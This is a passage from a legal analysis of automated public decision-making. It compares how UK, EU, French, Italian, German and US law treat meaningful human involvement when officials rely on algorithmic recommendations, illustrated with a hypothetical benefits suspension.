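Article 22A now defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The parallel rule for law enforcement, in the provisions headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), uses the same test. Anyone applying Article 22A must also consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Carl's clicks would almost certainly not count as meaningful involvement, but Ben's work would, because he checks which weeks triggered the label and rings the employer.

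If a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22B adds restrictions if the decision uses sensitive data. Article 22D lets ministers specify when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

For other data, the British rules have moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. An authority no longer has to fit a routine automated decision into one of the three exceptions in the old article, but it still needs the legal power to make the decision and a lawful basis for using the data.

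The safeguards in Articles 22B and 22C do not apply once human involvement is meaningful, however much the software shaped the result. The Home Office's AI summaries of asylum interviews are an example. These interviews are full of sensitive information about religion, politics and health, so a fully automated refusal would face the strictest version of the rules. But if a caseworker reads the summary, considers it and refuses the claim, the decision counts as human, even if the summary left out a fact that would have changed her mind.

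British courts might also decide a case like SCHUFA differently. They may take account of EU rulings made after 2020 but do not have to follow them. Article 22A refers to human involvement "in the taking of the decision", which puts the focus on the official who signs. However, the law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision making* reports that the ICO's draft guidance gives "decision" a broad meaning, which might allow an influential score to be treated as a decision in its own right.

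### What counts as meaningful involvement

The EU's data protection authorities set out the basic European test in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply automated profiles without any real influence on the result. The guidelines predate SCHUFA and focus on the person who reviews an output. Under SCHUFA, it also matters whether the output was already decisive.

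The ICO published draft guidance on the new British rules on 31 March 2026 in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The law firm Keystone Law, advising employers on the British test, stresses that a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change the outcome. A right of appeal after the cleaner's payment has stopped would therefore not make the suspension a human decision. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

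The Dutch data protection authority consulted in 2025 on guidance about meaningful human intervention. The guidance covers the technology, the work process and how the organisation is run, as well as the individual reviewer. The authority warns that too little time or an unclear system can affect the outcome. Of the three approaches, this one best fits the evidence on defaults and friction, because it takes the screen and the workload into account.

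Some of these criteria are much easier to satisfy on paper than others. An office can give its staff authority with one sentence in a manual. Competence and information take more effort, because officers need training, the underlying records and some idea of what triggered a label. Time is easy to check. If an officer has twelve minutes per file and needs fifteen to read the payslips, he cannot meaningfully review every file, whatever his authority.

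How often officials override the system seems to be the most objective criterion, but an office could meet it without exercising judgement. If managers told staff to reject one recommendation in twenty, staff who picked the cases at random would look independent while adding errors. A regulator should therefore examine a sample of files as well as the override rate, and find out what officials did before they accepted a recommendation.

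Private employers have faced the same question. Uber said that employees had decided to deactivate drivers it suspected of fraud, but in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court was not persuaded that the employees' involvement had been much more than symbolic. Rijo attributes Uber's €825 million fine in 2026 to automated decisions under Article 22, and gives a driver deactivated by fraud software as a typical example of a decision that nobody meaningfully weighed. A public body that relies on its officials' involvement should likewise expect to have to show what they did.

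### The proposal to amend Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposed text replaces the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which organisations may make them. It also makes clear that an organisation can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

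The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on the proposal. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, expected in its *Newsletter Nr. 3/2025* (2025) that the talks would last at least two or three years, which would mean late 2027 at the earliest. In October 2026 Rijo still described the original Article 22 as the law in force. The amendment would matter less to public bodies than to companies, because it keeps authorisation by law as a separate exception. It also keeps the word "solely", so an authority would still have to ask whether its officials' involvement was real.

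### Where the threshold falls

The earlier model of when an officer overrides a recommendation illustrates what a threshold can miss. Suppose the program recommends suspension in 1,000 files, and the officer reads all of them. He is at least 70 percent sure that suspension is right in 500 and at least 70 percent sure that it is wrong in 200. In the remaining 300 he is less certain. If rejecting a recommendation takes so much effort that he does it only when he is at least 70 percent sure it is wrong, he will follow the recommendation in the 500 clear cases and the 300 doubtful ones, and reject it in the other 200.

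The officer overrides 20 percent of recommendations, more than twenty times the Polish rate, and he is in many ways independent. But if the screen had recommended payment instead, he would have suspended payments to only 500 people rather than 800. The recommendation therefore determined the outcome in 300 cases, where claimants lost their payments although the officer was unsure they should.

A court would probably find that a human had decided all 1,000 cases, because the officer has authority, information and time, and often disagrees with the program. The 300 claimants would then have no right under Article 22 to human intervention or an explanation of the program. If the court found the recommendation decisive, the office would need a law authorising automated decisions for the whole practice, including the 700 cases that the officer had decided on his own judgement. The 300 cases would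 also be hard to identify, because their letters look like all the others and the officer may not know which files he would have decided differently.

Article 22 applies more readily to systems that leave officials almost no part in the decision. It covers Carl's unopened files and, after SCHUFA, can cover a score that nearly always leads to refusal, even if someone signs each letter. It is much less useful against a summary that leaves something out, a missing option, or a text box that appears only when an officer rejects a recommendation, because these features can change many decisions while the official's involvement remains meaningful.

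*When is a decision automated?* makes a broader version of this criticism, arguing that the legal definitions miss systems that assist people instead of replacing them. It proposes a classification that would identify the fundamental rights at stake and the law of the sector, whether or not a decision counts as automated. Some existing rules already apply to decisions that are not solely automated. The GDPR requires fairness and accuracy whenever an authority uses personal data, so a regulator could object to one-sided friction without first proving that a computer made the decision. The human-oversight duty in the EU's AI Act and the English duty of reasonable inquiry, known from the *Tameside* case, do not require a decision to be solely automated either.

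## What do constitutions require of automated public decisions?

Constitutional rules limit what a statute may authorise, and they are harder to change than data protection law, which the British Parliament rewrote in 2025. Few constitutions mention machines, so lawyers derive the limits on automated decisions from older principles about accountability, dignity, fair procedure and public office.

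Each principle gives a reason against letting a program decide alone, but it is less clear how they help when an official has signed the letter. Suppose the cleaner's file opens with "suspend payment" already filled in. The officer reads her payslips, cannot make up his mind and leaves the entry as it is. He would also have left "continue payment" if that had been filled in, so the default determined the outcome even though an official formally made the decision.

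### Four arguments for a human decision

German scholars have developed the argument from accountability in most detail. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, derives all state authority from the people. Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a constitutional lawyer and judge, described an unbroken chain of legitimation from voters through parliament and ministers to the individual official.

1. Only people who answer to the public through this chain may exercise public power.
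2. A program answers to nobody.
3. A program may therefore not exercise public power.

The main objection is that the minister who approves a program can answer for it. A clerk who applies a detailed circular has no choice either, yet nobody thinks the circular breaks the chain. The argument about the chain also does little for the cleaner, because the officer belongs to the chain and his name is on her letter. It would help her more if someone had to answer for filling in "suspend payment", but that person's name is not on the letter.

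The argument from dignity also has German roots. In the 1950s the jurist Günter Dürig proposed that the state violates human dignity when it reduces a person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity.

1. The state may not treat a person as a mere object.
2. A program that judges someone only by comparing her data with other people's treats her as an object of calculation.
3. The state may therefore not leave its judgement of her to such a program.

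Bremen's 1947 state constitution declares that "Man outranks technology and machines". Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer connect this principle with keeping electronic procedures voluntary, which falls far short of banning automated decisions. They also report the narrower idea of fairness in the individual case. Police measures can severely restrict a person's freedom, so officials must analyse each situation, while routine tax assessments suit automation.

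Taken literally, Dürig's formula would prohibit too much, since an automatic tax notice also treats the taxpayer as a set of figures. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court conceded in 1970 that the formula can only indicate a direction, because people are often mere objects of the law. Dignity is more convincing as a limit on serious decisions made without anyone listening to the person affected. The officer in the cleaner's case read her payslips, so she would struggle to show that he treated her as an object, even though the default determined the outcome.

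The third argument concerns rights of defence and judicial review.

1. People must be able to challenge a public decision before a court.
2. They can do so only if they know the reasons for it.
3. An output that nobody can explain supplies no such reasons.
4. An authority may therefore not base a decision on such an output.

Critics reply that human reasons can be just as unreliable, because a court can read what the official wrote but cannot see what led him to his decision. The cleaner's officer could write, truthfully and clearly, that her uneven payslips raised a doubt. He could also have given plausible reasons for continuing the payment, because a doubtful case has reasons on both sides. A duty to give reasons would expose the default only if he also had to disclose the recommendation on his screen and what he did with it.

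The last argument starts from the statute that confers the power.

1. The statute gives a choice to a particular authority.
2. The authority may pass that choice only to those whom the law allows to exercise it.
3. If a program's output settles the case, nobody whom the law allows to choose has chosen.
4. The authority has therefore failed to exercise its power.

An authority can object that it exercised its power when it adopted the program's rules. The objection is serious, but the argument still fits the cleaner's case best, because the statute gave the authority several lawful options and nobody chose between them in her case. If the authority replies that the head of the office chose suspension for every doubtful case, it admits that it has a general rule, and a court can then consider whether the statute allows one.

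### When a French authority may decide by algorithm alone

In 2018 the French parliament passed a law that allowed authorities to base some individual decisions solely on an algorithm. A group of senators challenged the law, and France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld these provisions in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018).

The senators argued that an authority deciding by algorithm gives up its power to assess individual situations, and that if the algorithm could revise its own rules, the authority would not know which rules it had applied. The Conseil constitutionnel answered that the law only let authorities assess a person's situation through rules and criteria that the body responsible for the processing had defined in advance. The law did not let them act without a legal basis or apply anything other than existing law. The judges thus accepted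 that an authority can exercise its judgement when it sets the criteria, before it considers any individual case.

They also relied on three conditions in the legislation:

1. The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it cannot explain how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not use the algorithm as the sole basis.
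2. The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which then has to decide without relying exclusively on the algorithm. She can also go to court, where the judge may demand the algorithm's characteristics.
3. The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health or sexual orientation.

The responsible body must also control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it processed the person's case. The Conseil therefore barred decisions based solely on self-learning algorithms that can revise their own rules without that body's control and validation.

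The bar on systems that revise their own rules unsupervised does not cover all machine learning. An agency could comply by training a model on old files, freezing it and approving each update. The agency might still fail in its duty to explain, since approving a model's accuracy is much easier than telling a claimant in detail why her claim was refused.

Most of these protections apply only when the algorithm is the sole basis for a decision. An authority that may not let a secret or self-revising algorithm decide alone can avoid the ban by showing the output to an officer and having the officer sign the decision. The right of appeal has a similar weakness. The official who hears the appeal must not rely "exclusively" on the algorithm, but starts with a decision already in place and can let it stand.

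Disclosure is more useful to the cleaner. Lanna (2026), in *France*, lists four duties for French authorities that use algorithms: to publish general information, to mention the algorithm in the decision, to explain it on request and to disclose the source code. The French rules on explaining individual decisions also cover those that rest only partly on an algorithm. Anyone who asks is entitled to learn how, and how much, the processing contributed. An honest official would tell the cleaner that the program filled in "suspend payment" and the officer did not change it. French authorities design most of their algorithms themselves, according to Lanna, so they should less often have to protect a supplier's secrets.

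### Individual review of passenger records

The EU's passenger-records directive requires airlines to send booking data to a national unit, which searches it for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The unit compares the data with police databases and can test it against "pre-determined criteria". A Belgian human-rights group challenged the system, and in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) the CJEU interpreted the directive in light of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same rank as the EU treaties.

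The directive requires staff to review every match individually by non-automated means. According to European Commission figures that the judges cited, reviewers found that at least five in six of the people the system flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. Reviewers who reject that many matches are doing more than confirming the system's results.

The CJEU held that staff reviewing a match need clear, objective criteria for deciding whether it really concerns someone who may be involved in serious crime, and whether the result is discriminatory. The unit must document its reviews. It may not pass a match to the police or other authorities if the review leaves no reasonable suspicion. Those authorities must take the human review into account before they make any decision that seriously affects the passenger, and where appropriate must prefer it to the automated result.

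These rules reverse the usual default. A reviewer who finds no adequate grounds for suspicion must drop the match, so the passenger gets the benefit of the doubt. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be a screen that opened with "continue payment" and an officer who needed his own grounds to change it, so the cleaner would keep her money.

But the judgment interprets a directive on the surveillance of air passengers, most of whom are under no suspicion, and that directive does not bind a benefits office. The review also covers only the people the system has flagged, so it cannot correct a failure to flag someone.

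The CJEU went further than the French court on machine learning. It held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. The ban applies even though a person reviews every match. The judges reasoned that if nobody can understand why a program produced a match, the individual review could become redundant and the passenger could lose her right to an effective remedy in court. The ban rests on the wording of the directive, but the reasoning about remedies applies wherever an official has to check an output he cannot understand.

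In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found the rules on automated police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg unconstitutional. It warned that self-learning systems could move away from their original programming until the state lost control of them.

### Scores that may inform but not determine

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The judge nevertheless mentioned them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's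 record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The company kept its method secret, so he could not test the accuracy of the scores. He also objected that COMPAS relied on data about groups, which denied him an individualized sentence, and that it took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score as long as it does not determine the outcome, and that "other independent factors" supported the decision in this case.

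MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) reported that judges may not use a COMPAS risk score to decide how severe a sentence should be, and should explain that the score is only one factor among many. According to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, reports containing the scores must also warn that the scoring method is secret, that COMPAS has not been validated in Wisconsin, and that studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates Black offenders as high-risk.

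The ruling leaves room for two tests. The first is whether other factors support the decision. The cleaner's suspension would pass this test, because her uneven payslips give it some support. The second is whether the decision would have been the same without the software, and her suspension would fail that one. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, but he said so while defending it against a challenge. Even an honest judge may not know how he would have decided without seeing the scores.

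The law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica that, all else being equal, a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely. If he is right, a judge could follow all the instructions in *Loomis* and still be swayed by the score in close cases.

### The practical force of an automated output

*Loomis* is one of the main examples in *L'algoritmo incostituzionale* (2019), by Andrea Simoncini, a constitutional lawyer in Florence. He notes that the Wisconsin court tolerated the algorithm's secrecy because a judge made the decision. The French conditions similarly allow an algorithm that is too secret to decide alone to advise an official. This serves the person affected poorly if the official's involvement is merely formal, because she gets neither an explanation of the algorithm nor an independent judgement.

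Simoncini argues that human involvement weakens over time. Once an authority introduces an automated system, its output tends to determine the decision, mainly because relying on it is convenient. An official who adopts the output avoids the work of examining the case and justifying the result, and can present the decision as scientific or neutral. Departing from the output involves both work and risk. Simoncini calls this effect "default-option force", a term borrowed from nudge theory.

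Simoncini thinks that a rule against relying *solely* on an algorithm is almost useless to the person affected. She would have to prove that the official added nothing, and the official can always reply that he considered the output and independently agreed with it. *L'algoritmo incostituzionale* suggests treating the rule as satisfied only if the official can give his own reasons for following the output, or can at least explain its logic. Simoncini also wants authorities to build the protection of rights into systems when they design them, even while the risks are uncertain.

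The claim that automated systems capture decisions over time is too general. It fits Polish job centres well, but judges in Kentucky and Virginia relied less on automated advice as the years passed. Simoncini argued from law and theory and did not measure how officials behave. His account of the force of default options has better support, because American immigration officers released fewer people after their software stopped recommending release.

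Requiring officials to give their own reasons would help against someone like Carl, who could not give any without opening the file. It would help less in the cleaner's case, where the officer has read the payslips and can find a reason for either outcome. Generative AI weakens the requirement further, since officials can now have the software draft their reasons as well.

### A reserve of humanity

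In *Inteligencia artificial, Derecho administrativo y reserva de humanidad* (2019), Juli Ponce Solé, an administrative lawyer at the University of Barcelona, argues for a "reserve of humanity" that would keep some decisions away from machines altogether. The Spanish term, *reserva de humanidad*, echoes *reserva de ley*, the rule that only a statute may regulate certain matters.

Ponce Solé bases his argument on the right to good administration, which obliges officials to weigh the relevant facts and interests with due care. He argues that when officials have discretionary power, this requires empathy, the ability to imagine what a decision will mean for the person affected. Machines have no empathy, so they should not exercise discretion, though they may help the people who do. Bound powers are easier to automate because the law leaves officials nothing to weigh.

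One objection is that human empathy is uneven, as the overrides in Kentucky's courts suggest, and that an officer with twelve minutes per file may have little time to imagine anyone's circumstances. Ponce Solé can reply that these are reasons to supervise officials better and give them more time, but a person choosing between a hurried officer and a consistent program might still prefer the program.

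If the reserve of humanity is only a rule about who decides, it does not cover the cleaner's suspension, because a human took that decision, but the reason for the rule still applies. If discretion is reserved for people because they can weigh how a suspension would affect someone's ability to pay rent, an officer who leaves the matter to a default has not exercised the judgement that justified reserving it for him. Courts would have to examine how he decided as well as his job title, and how he decided is much harder to prove.

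### Against a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four possible justifications for such a right and finds that none supports it: that humans decide more accurately, that people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that the state owes everyone a reasoned and individual judgement, and that machine decisions harm others besides the person concerned.

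Much of Huq's case rests on comparing machines with actual officials, who also judge individuals by generalising from others and may not give their real reasons. The bail study, in which most judges did worse than the algorithm, gives him some support. Huq would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that meets standards of due process, privacy and equality as well as accuracy.

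In the narrow statistical sense, a score is well calibrated if the predicted risk matches the actual rate. If a program gives each of 100 claimants a 30 percent chance of having concealed earnings, about 30 of them should have done so. A right to well-calibrated scores would have helped the people caught by Michigan's wage averaging. It would also let claimants challenge a bad score without first proving that it was the sole basis of the decision.

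But even if the risk score were perfectly calibrated, the cleaner's file would still have a default. A 30 percent risk could be accurate whether the screen opened with "suspend payment" or "continue payment", and a right to a good estimate does not determine who chooses between them.

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue from American constitutional doctrine that machine learning can fit comfortably within existing law if agencies use it responsibly. One possible obstacle is the nondelegation doctrine, which lets Congress hand decisions to an agency only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Coglianese and Lehr reply that programmers must state an algorithm's goal in mathematical terms, which is more precise than many statutory standards courts have accepted. They also compare algorithms to measuring instruments, which officials have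 always been free to use.

The comparison with a thermometer suits a risk estimate better than a recommendation. The red label on the cleaner's file is a recommendation, whereas a thermometer reading of 12 degrees in a claimant's flat does not include a decision to refuse her a heating grant.

On due process, Coglianese and Lehr apply the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. Courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. An accurate algorithm does well on this test. If hearings would catch half of a program's wrongful suspensions, 100 hearings would prevent one when 2 percent of suspensions are wrong and 20 when 40 percent are. How well an algorithm does on the test depends on error rates that an agency may not have measured before it starts suspending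 payments.

The *Mathews* test can help with non-exclusive decisions because it does not depend on whether a person or a program decided. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court let people accused of benefit fraud seek damages under the state constitution after they alleged that the agency had taken their money without proper notice or a chance to be heard. A claimant needs notice and a hearing just as much when an investigator has confirmed the program's finding. A hearing before the suspension would let the cleaner explain her uneven hours while her payments continued, whatever the screen had filled in.

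## Which decisions does continental administrative law keep for officials?

Continental legal systems use two main techniques to keep human judgement in administrative decisions. Italy regulates the official's role by requiring that someone in the authority be able to check and reject a program's output. Germany limits automation by type of power, and lets a program decide alone only where the law leaves the authority nothing to choose or evaluate.

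In the cleaner's case, Italian courts would expect an official to be able to check the program's result, whether the authority ends payment under the fixed savings limit or suspends it over a doubt about her earnings. Under Germany's general rule, a program could make the savings decision alone if a statute allowed it, but an official would have to make the decision to suspend. The rule does not regulate how the official uses the program's advice.

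### The Italian teachers' cases

In 2015 Italy began a special plan to hire teachers for its state schools. The education ministry used a computer program to assign posts, and used one again for transfers in 2016. Some teachers with years of service had to move hundreds of kilometres to areas they had never requested, and could not find out why.

The lawsuits went to TAR Lazio, the regional administrative court in Rome. It dismissed one group's claim in December 2016, but a few months later TAR Lazio (2017) ruled for a teachers' union that wanted access to the transfer algorithm. Computer experts from two Rome universities then examined the source code on the union's behalf. According to the local news site Molise Tabloid, they found many anomalies and had little doubt that the algorithm had caused wrong assignments.

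In 2018 the court turned against automation itself. It held that computers may only assist an administrative procedure, and that the ministry had left the transfers to an algorithm without any administrative activity of its own. *L'algoritmo, intelligente ma non troppo* (Nicotra and Varone, 2019) discusses the court's objection that an impersonal mechanism cannot assess individual cases. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026) report in *Italy* that the court held in a similar case in 2019 that even a preset algorithm can never guarantee the protections of the general law on administrative procedure.

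That went too far for a task of this kind. The hiring statute required the ministry to go through each teacher's preferences in order and look for a matching post, which a correct program can do faster and more consistently than clerks. The teachers' strongest complaint was that this program seemed to have done this incorrectly.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, took a different view in *Cons. Stato Sez. VI, n. 2270* (April 2019), an appeal by the teachers who had lost in 2016. The judges thought authorities should be encouraged to automate standardised procedures that rely on verifiable data and involve no discretion. They even considered excluding human intervention a proper way to meet the constitutional duty of efficient administration when a procedure merely sorts by rules that people have written.

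The teachers still won. Lower-ranked colleagues had received the posts they wanted a few weeks later, and nobody could explain how the program had assigned the posts. The court held that this opacity was enough to make the procedure unlawful.

Seven weeks later, TAR Lazio's *Sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606* (2019) still adopted the court's 2018 reasoning in full. The ministry had appealed against one of the 2018 rulings, and the Consiglio di Stato decided that appeal in December in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019). It rejected the ministry's arguments about the algorithm, so the teachers won again, but it also rejected the idea that automation was unlawful in itself. The judges saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to bound powers and thought discretionary decisions, especially technical ones, could also benefit from them.

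### Three principles

Carloni's *I principi della legalità algoritmica* divides the Italian case law into two phases. In the first, the courts debated whether a program could be more than a tool and whether one could be used for discretionary decisions. The second rests on three principles from the December judgment: transparency, non-exclusivity and non-discrimination.

Transparency covers who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, which data it uses and what priority it gives each factor. The authority must translate the formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can understand it. It cannot refuse on the ground that its supplier wants to keep the program secret, since a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency this requires.

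Non-discrimination requires the authority to use suitable statistical methods, correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects.

The non-exclusivity principle requires a human contribution capable of "controlling, validating or refuting" the automated decision. Italy's Consiglio di Stato drew on Article 22 of the GDPR, which allows exceptions, but required that there always be an identifiable person who answers for the decision and can verify it.

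The three verbs require different things of an authority. To control an output, an official needs the data and some understanding of the program. To validate it, he needs a reason to think it right in this case. To refute it, he needs the power to replace it with another decision. However, the wording requires only that he be *capable* of all this, and Carl is capable of opening the files even though he confirms red labels without doing so.

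It is also unclear how many decisions one person can cover. Galetta and D'Ancona suggest that the principle may require an internal algorithm manager, who could explain the program and show that the authority is not subordinate to it. *Considerazioni sul procedimento di reclutamento algoritmico*, on public recruitment, links human oversight to the official whom Italian law already makes responsible for each procedure. Either arrangement could suit the teachers' transfers, where the important question was whether the program followed the statute. Neither is enough for the cleaner, because someone who can explain the red label to her may never have read her payslips.

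For some tasks, keeping people out of the process is itself a safeguard. In October 2019 the Consiglio di Stato upheld the automated marking of answer sheets in a public recruitment competition, partly because it protects the candidates' anonymity. Checking the marking program would be useful here, but having an examiner reconsider each paper would make little sense.

### The principle in legislation

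Italy has since written the principle into two statutes. Article 30 of the 2023 Public Contracts Code encourages authorities to automate procurement. Article 30(3)(b) repeats the court's formula almost word for word, requiring a human contribution capable of controlling, validating or refuting the automated decision. Article 30(5) also requires authorities to publish a list of the technologies they use. The code protects companies that bid for public contracts, but Galetta and D'Ancona report that some scholars would extend its principles to everyone affected by automated administration.

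Law 132/2025, Italy's general statute on artificial intelligence, covers all public administration. Article 14(2) allows AI only to support administrative decisions. The authority must respect the "autonomy and decision-making power" of the person who takes the decision, who "remains solely responsible" for it. Article 14(1) requires that people affected can find out how the system works and that its use is traceable. Article 14(3) requires training and organisational measures.

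The new law is limited by its definition of AI, taken from the EU's AI Act, which covers systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. A 2021 judgment quoted in *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* (Benelli, 2025) similarly distinguishes a traditional algorithm, which applies preset rules, from AI, which keeps developing new criteria from data. A program that only applies fixed rules, as the one for the teachers was supposed to do, would therefore probably fall outside Article 14. So might a program that compares the cleaner's declared earnings with her employer's reports. For these programs, claimants still have to rely on the principle as the courts developed it.

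Article 14(2) also leaves open what the official has to do. Ferrari Zumbini reads it as requiring officials to review every output and not accept it passively, which fits the law's purpose but goes beyond its wording. The same statute is more specific about courts, where Article 15(1) reserves to the judge the interpretation of the law, the assessment of facts and evidence, and the decision itself. A similar list for administration would have made it much harder to defend an official who never looked at the evidence.

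Italy's data protection authority has shown what such a duty might look like. When the tax agency selects taxpayers by algorithm, qualified staff must assess each person's position as a whole before they summon anyone. This requirement specifies what staff must examine and when. By contrast, making the official "solely responsible" may only give him another reason to fear blame for wrongly overriding the system.

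### Germany's limit on full automation

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits automation for that type of decision and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. Lawmakers therefore choose which procedures are suitable, and an office cannot automate a decision on its own initiative. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find only a few practical examples under the general rules, including broadcasting-fee notices and vehicle registration.

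A bound power can still require difficult judgement, for instance when the outcome depends on whether there is a "prevailing public interest". The history of section 35a does not support some scholars' view that such cases should not be automated. Conversely, even when a statute grants discretion, the facts can leave only one lawful outcome. German lawyers call this a reduction of discretion to zero, and automation may then be lawful.

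Section 35a does not apply everywhere in Germany either. Tax and social welfare have their own procedural codes, and the welfare code allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. It does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions, so a German benefits office would work under a looser rule than Section 35a. Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 also dropped the limit on discretion. The Act requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and to offer advice and hearings with a person whose contact details are easy to find.

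An authority that automates must still consider relevant facts that a person has supplied and the program would miss. If the cleaner wrote that her employer paid her in one month for work she did in another, somebody would have to take this into account. Taxpayers can also ask for an official to handle their return by making an entry in a special section of the form.

Section 35a does not apply to partly automated decisions, such as when a program scores a claimant and an official signs the suspension. German law sets up no other strong barrier to such assistance. Reserving discretionary decisions for officials assumes that they will use their discretion. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves partly automated decisions to the ordinary law on discretion, which lawmakers did not write for software that presents officials with a default choice.

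### Spain, Estonia, Austria and Finland

Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015 defines automated administrative action as an act that a public body performs entirely by electronic means, without the direct involvement of an official. It does not expressly confine such acts to bound powers, though some Spanish scholars read it that way. The region of Aragon has made the limit explicit. Article 43 of its Law 5/2021 bans automated acts that require subjective criteria, according to *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026). Like Germany's rule, Aragon's ban does not cover an official who signs what a program recommends.

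Estonia authorises automation statute by statute, as Germany does, but is much more willing to use it. An official must step in whenever the program cannot protect values such as privacy or the correctness of the decision. This rule depends more on what the program can do than on the type of power being exercised, and it works only if someone notices when the program falls short. Estonia is also preparing general rules on automation for its administrative procedure law.

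Austria's General Administrative Procedure Act requires an authorised person to approve a written decision, and without this approval the decision counts as never issued. Zußner describes a 1980 ruling in which the Constitutional Court accepted computer-generated decisions if they could be traced to the will of the responsible body. The official could approve the printouts, or approve the program in advance if it left its operator no choices. The approval requirement ensures that someone answers for the decision, but Carl's signature would satisfy it. The constitution gives the claimant more protection by requiring the authority to hear her before it decides and to give adequate reasons.

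Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, as amended in 2023, combines the two main techniques. An authority may automate a decision if nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the points that do. A caseworker could therefore judge whether the cleaner's explanation is credible and leave the calculation and the letter to the computer. Of these rules, Finland's connects the official's work most closely to the part of the decision that needs judgement, although the official could still assess those points as carelessly as Carl does.

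### When the weights decide

An authority can exercise much of its discretion before any official opens a file. In the April 2019 judgment, the Consiglio di Stato held that software cannot exercise discretion, so the authority must do so while designing the program. The algorithm must contain a definite answer for every possible case, however improbable. The authority must therefore balance the competing interests in advance, and keep testing and updating the program.

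Suppose a hospital ranks patients for surgery by severity and time spent waiting, each scored from 0 to 10. Elena scores 8 for severity and 4 for waiting, and Marco scores 5 and 9. The hospital has to decide how much each factor counts.

| Weights | Elena | Marco | First in line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 70%, waiting 30% | 6.8 | 6.2 | Elena |
| Severity 50%, waiting 50% | 6.0 | 7.0 | Marco |

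If severity has a weight of w, Elena's total is 8w + 4(1 − w) and Marco's is 5w + 9(1 − w). The totals are equal when w is 62.5 percent, and Elena ranks first at any higher weight. If the hospital also sets a threshold and operates this month only on patients with at least 6.5 points, only Elena qualifies under the first set of weights and only Marco under the second.

Both sets of weights could be lawful if the statute leaves the balance to the hospital. An official who checks the list will find that the program has added up the points correctly with either set. He can correct an error, such as a wrong date of referral, but he is unlikely to put Marco ahead of Elena just because he would have chosen different weights. If he did so for one patient, the others could complain of unequal treatment.

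If the hospital sets weights in advance, it can publish them, patients can criticise them and everyone is ranked by the same standard. German authorities have long limited their own discretion through internal guidelines, and scholars treat automation on that basis as a borderline case. The danger is that nobody with the authority to choose the weights does so. Ferrari Zumbini gives the example of a town that asks a company to optimise its bus routes without deciding whether short journeys, low costs or wide coverage matters most. The company's technicians then make a political choice, perhaps without realising it.

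She suggests that programs could present several plans with different weightings and let the authority choose. This works well for bus routes, which a council approves once, but it would be less helpful for an officer who handles forty files a day and needs a rule that treats similar claimants alike. The better safeguard for that officer is a public decision on the weights and a real power to depart from them when a case has features they don't cover.

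### The official who always agrees

Suppose Carl received 400 red labels last year under the discretionary clause and suspended payment every time. The statute allowed him to keep paying while he asked for payslips, but he never did.

Under the Italian technique, Carl's decisions are vulnerable to challenge if he did not open the files. He had the power to refute the label, but he neither controlled it nor had any reason to validate it. Galetta and D'Ancona offer a practical test, which is that an official who can explain the automated decision can reasonably confirm or reject it. Carl could not explain why the program had flagged the cleaner. On a narrow reading, however, the authority could reply that he was capable of a human contribution because he had the records, the training and a "reject" button.

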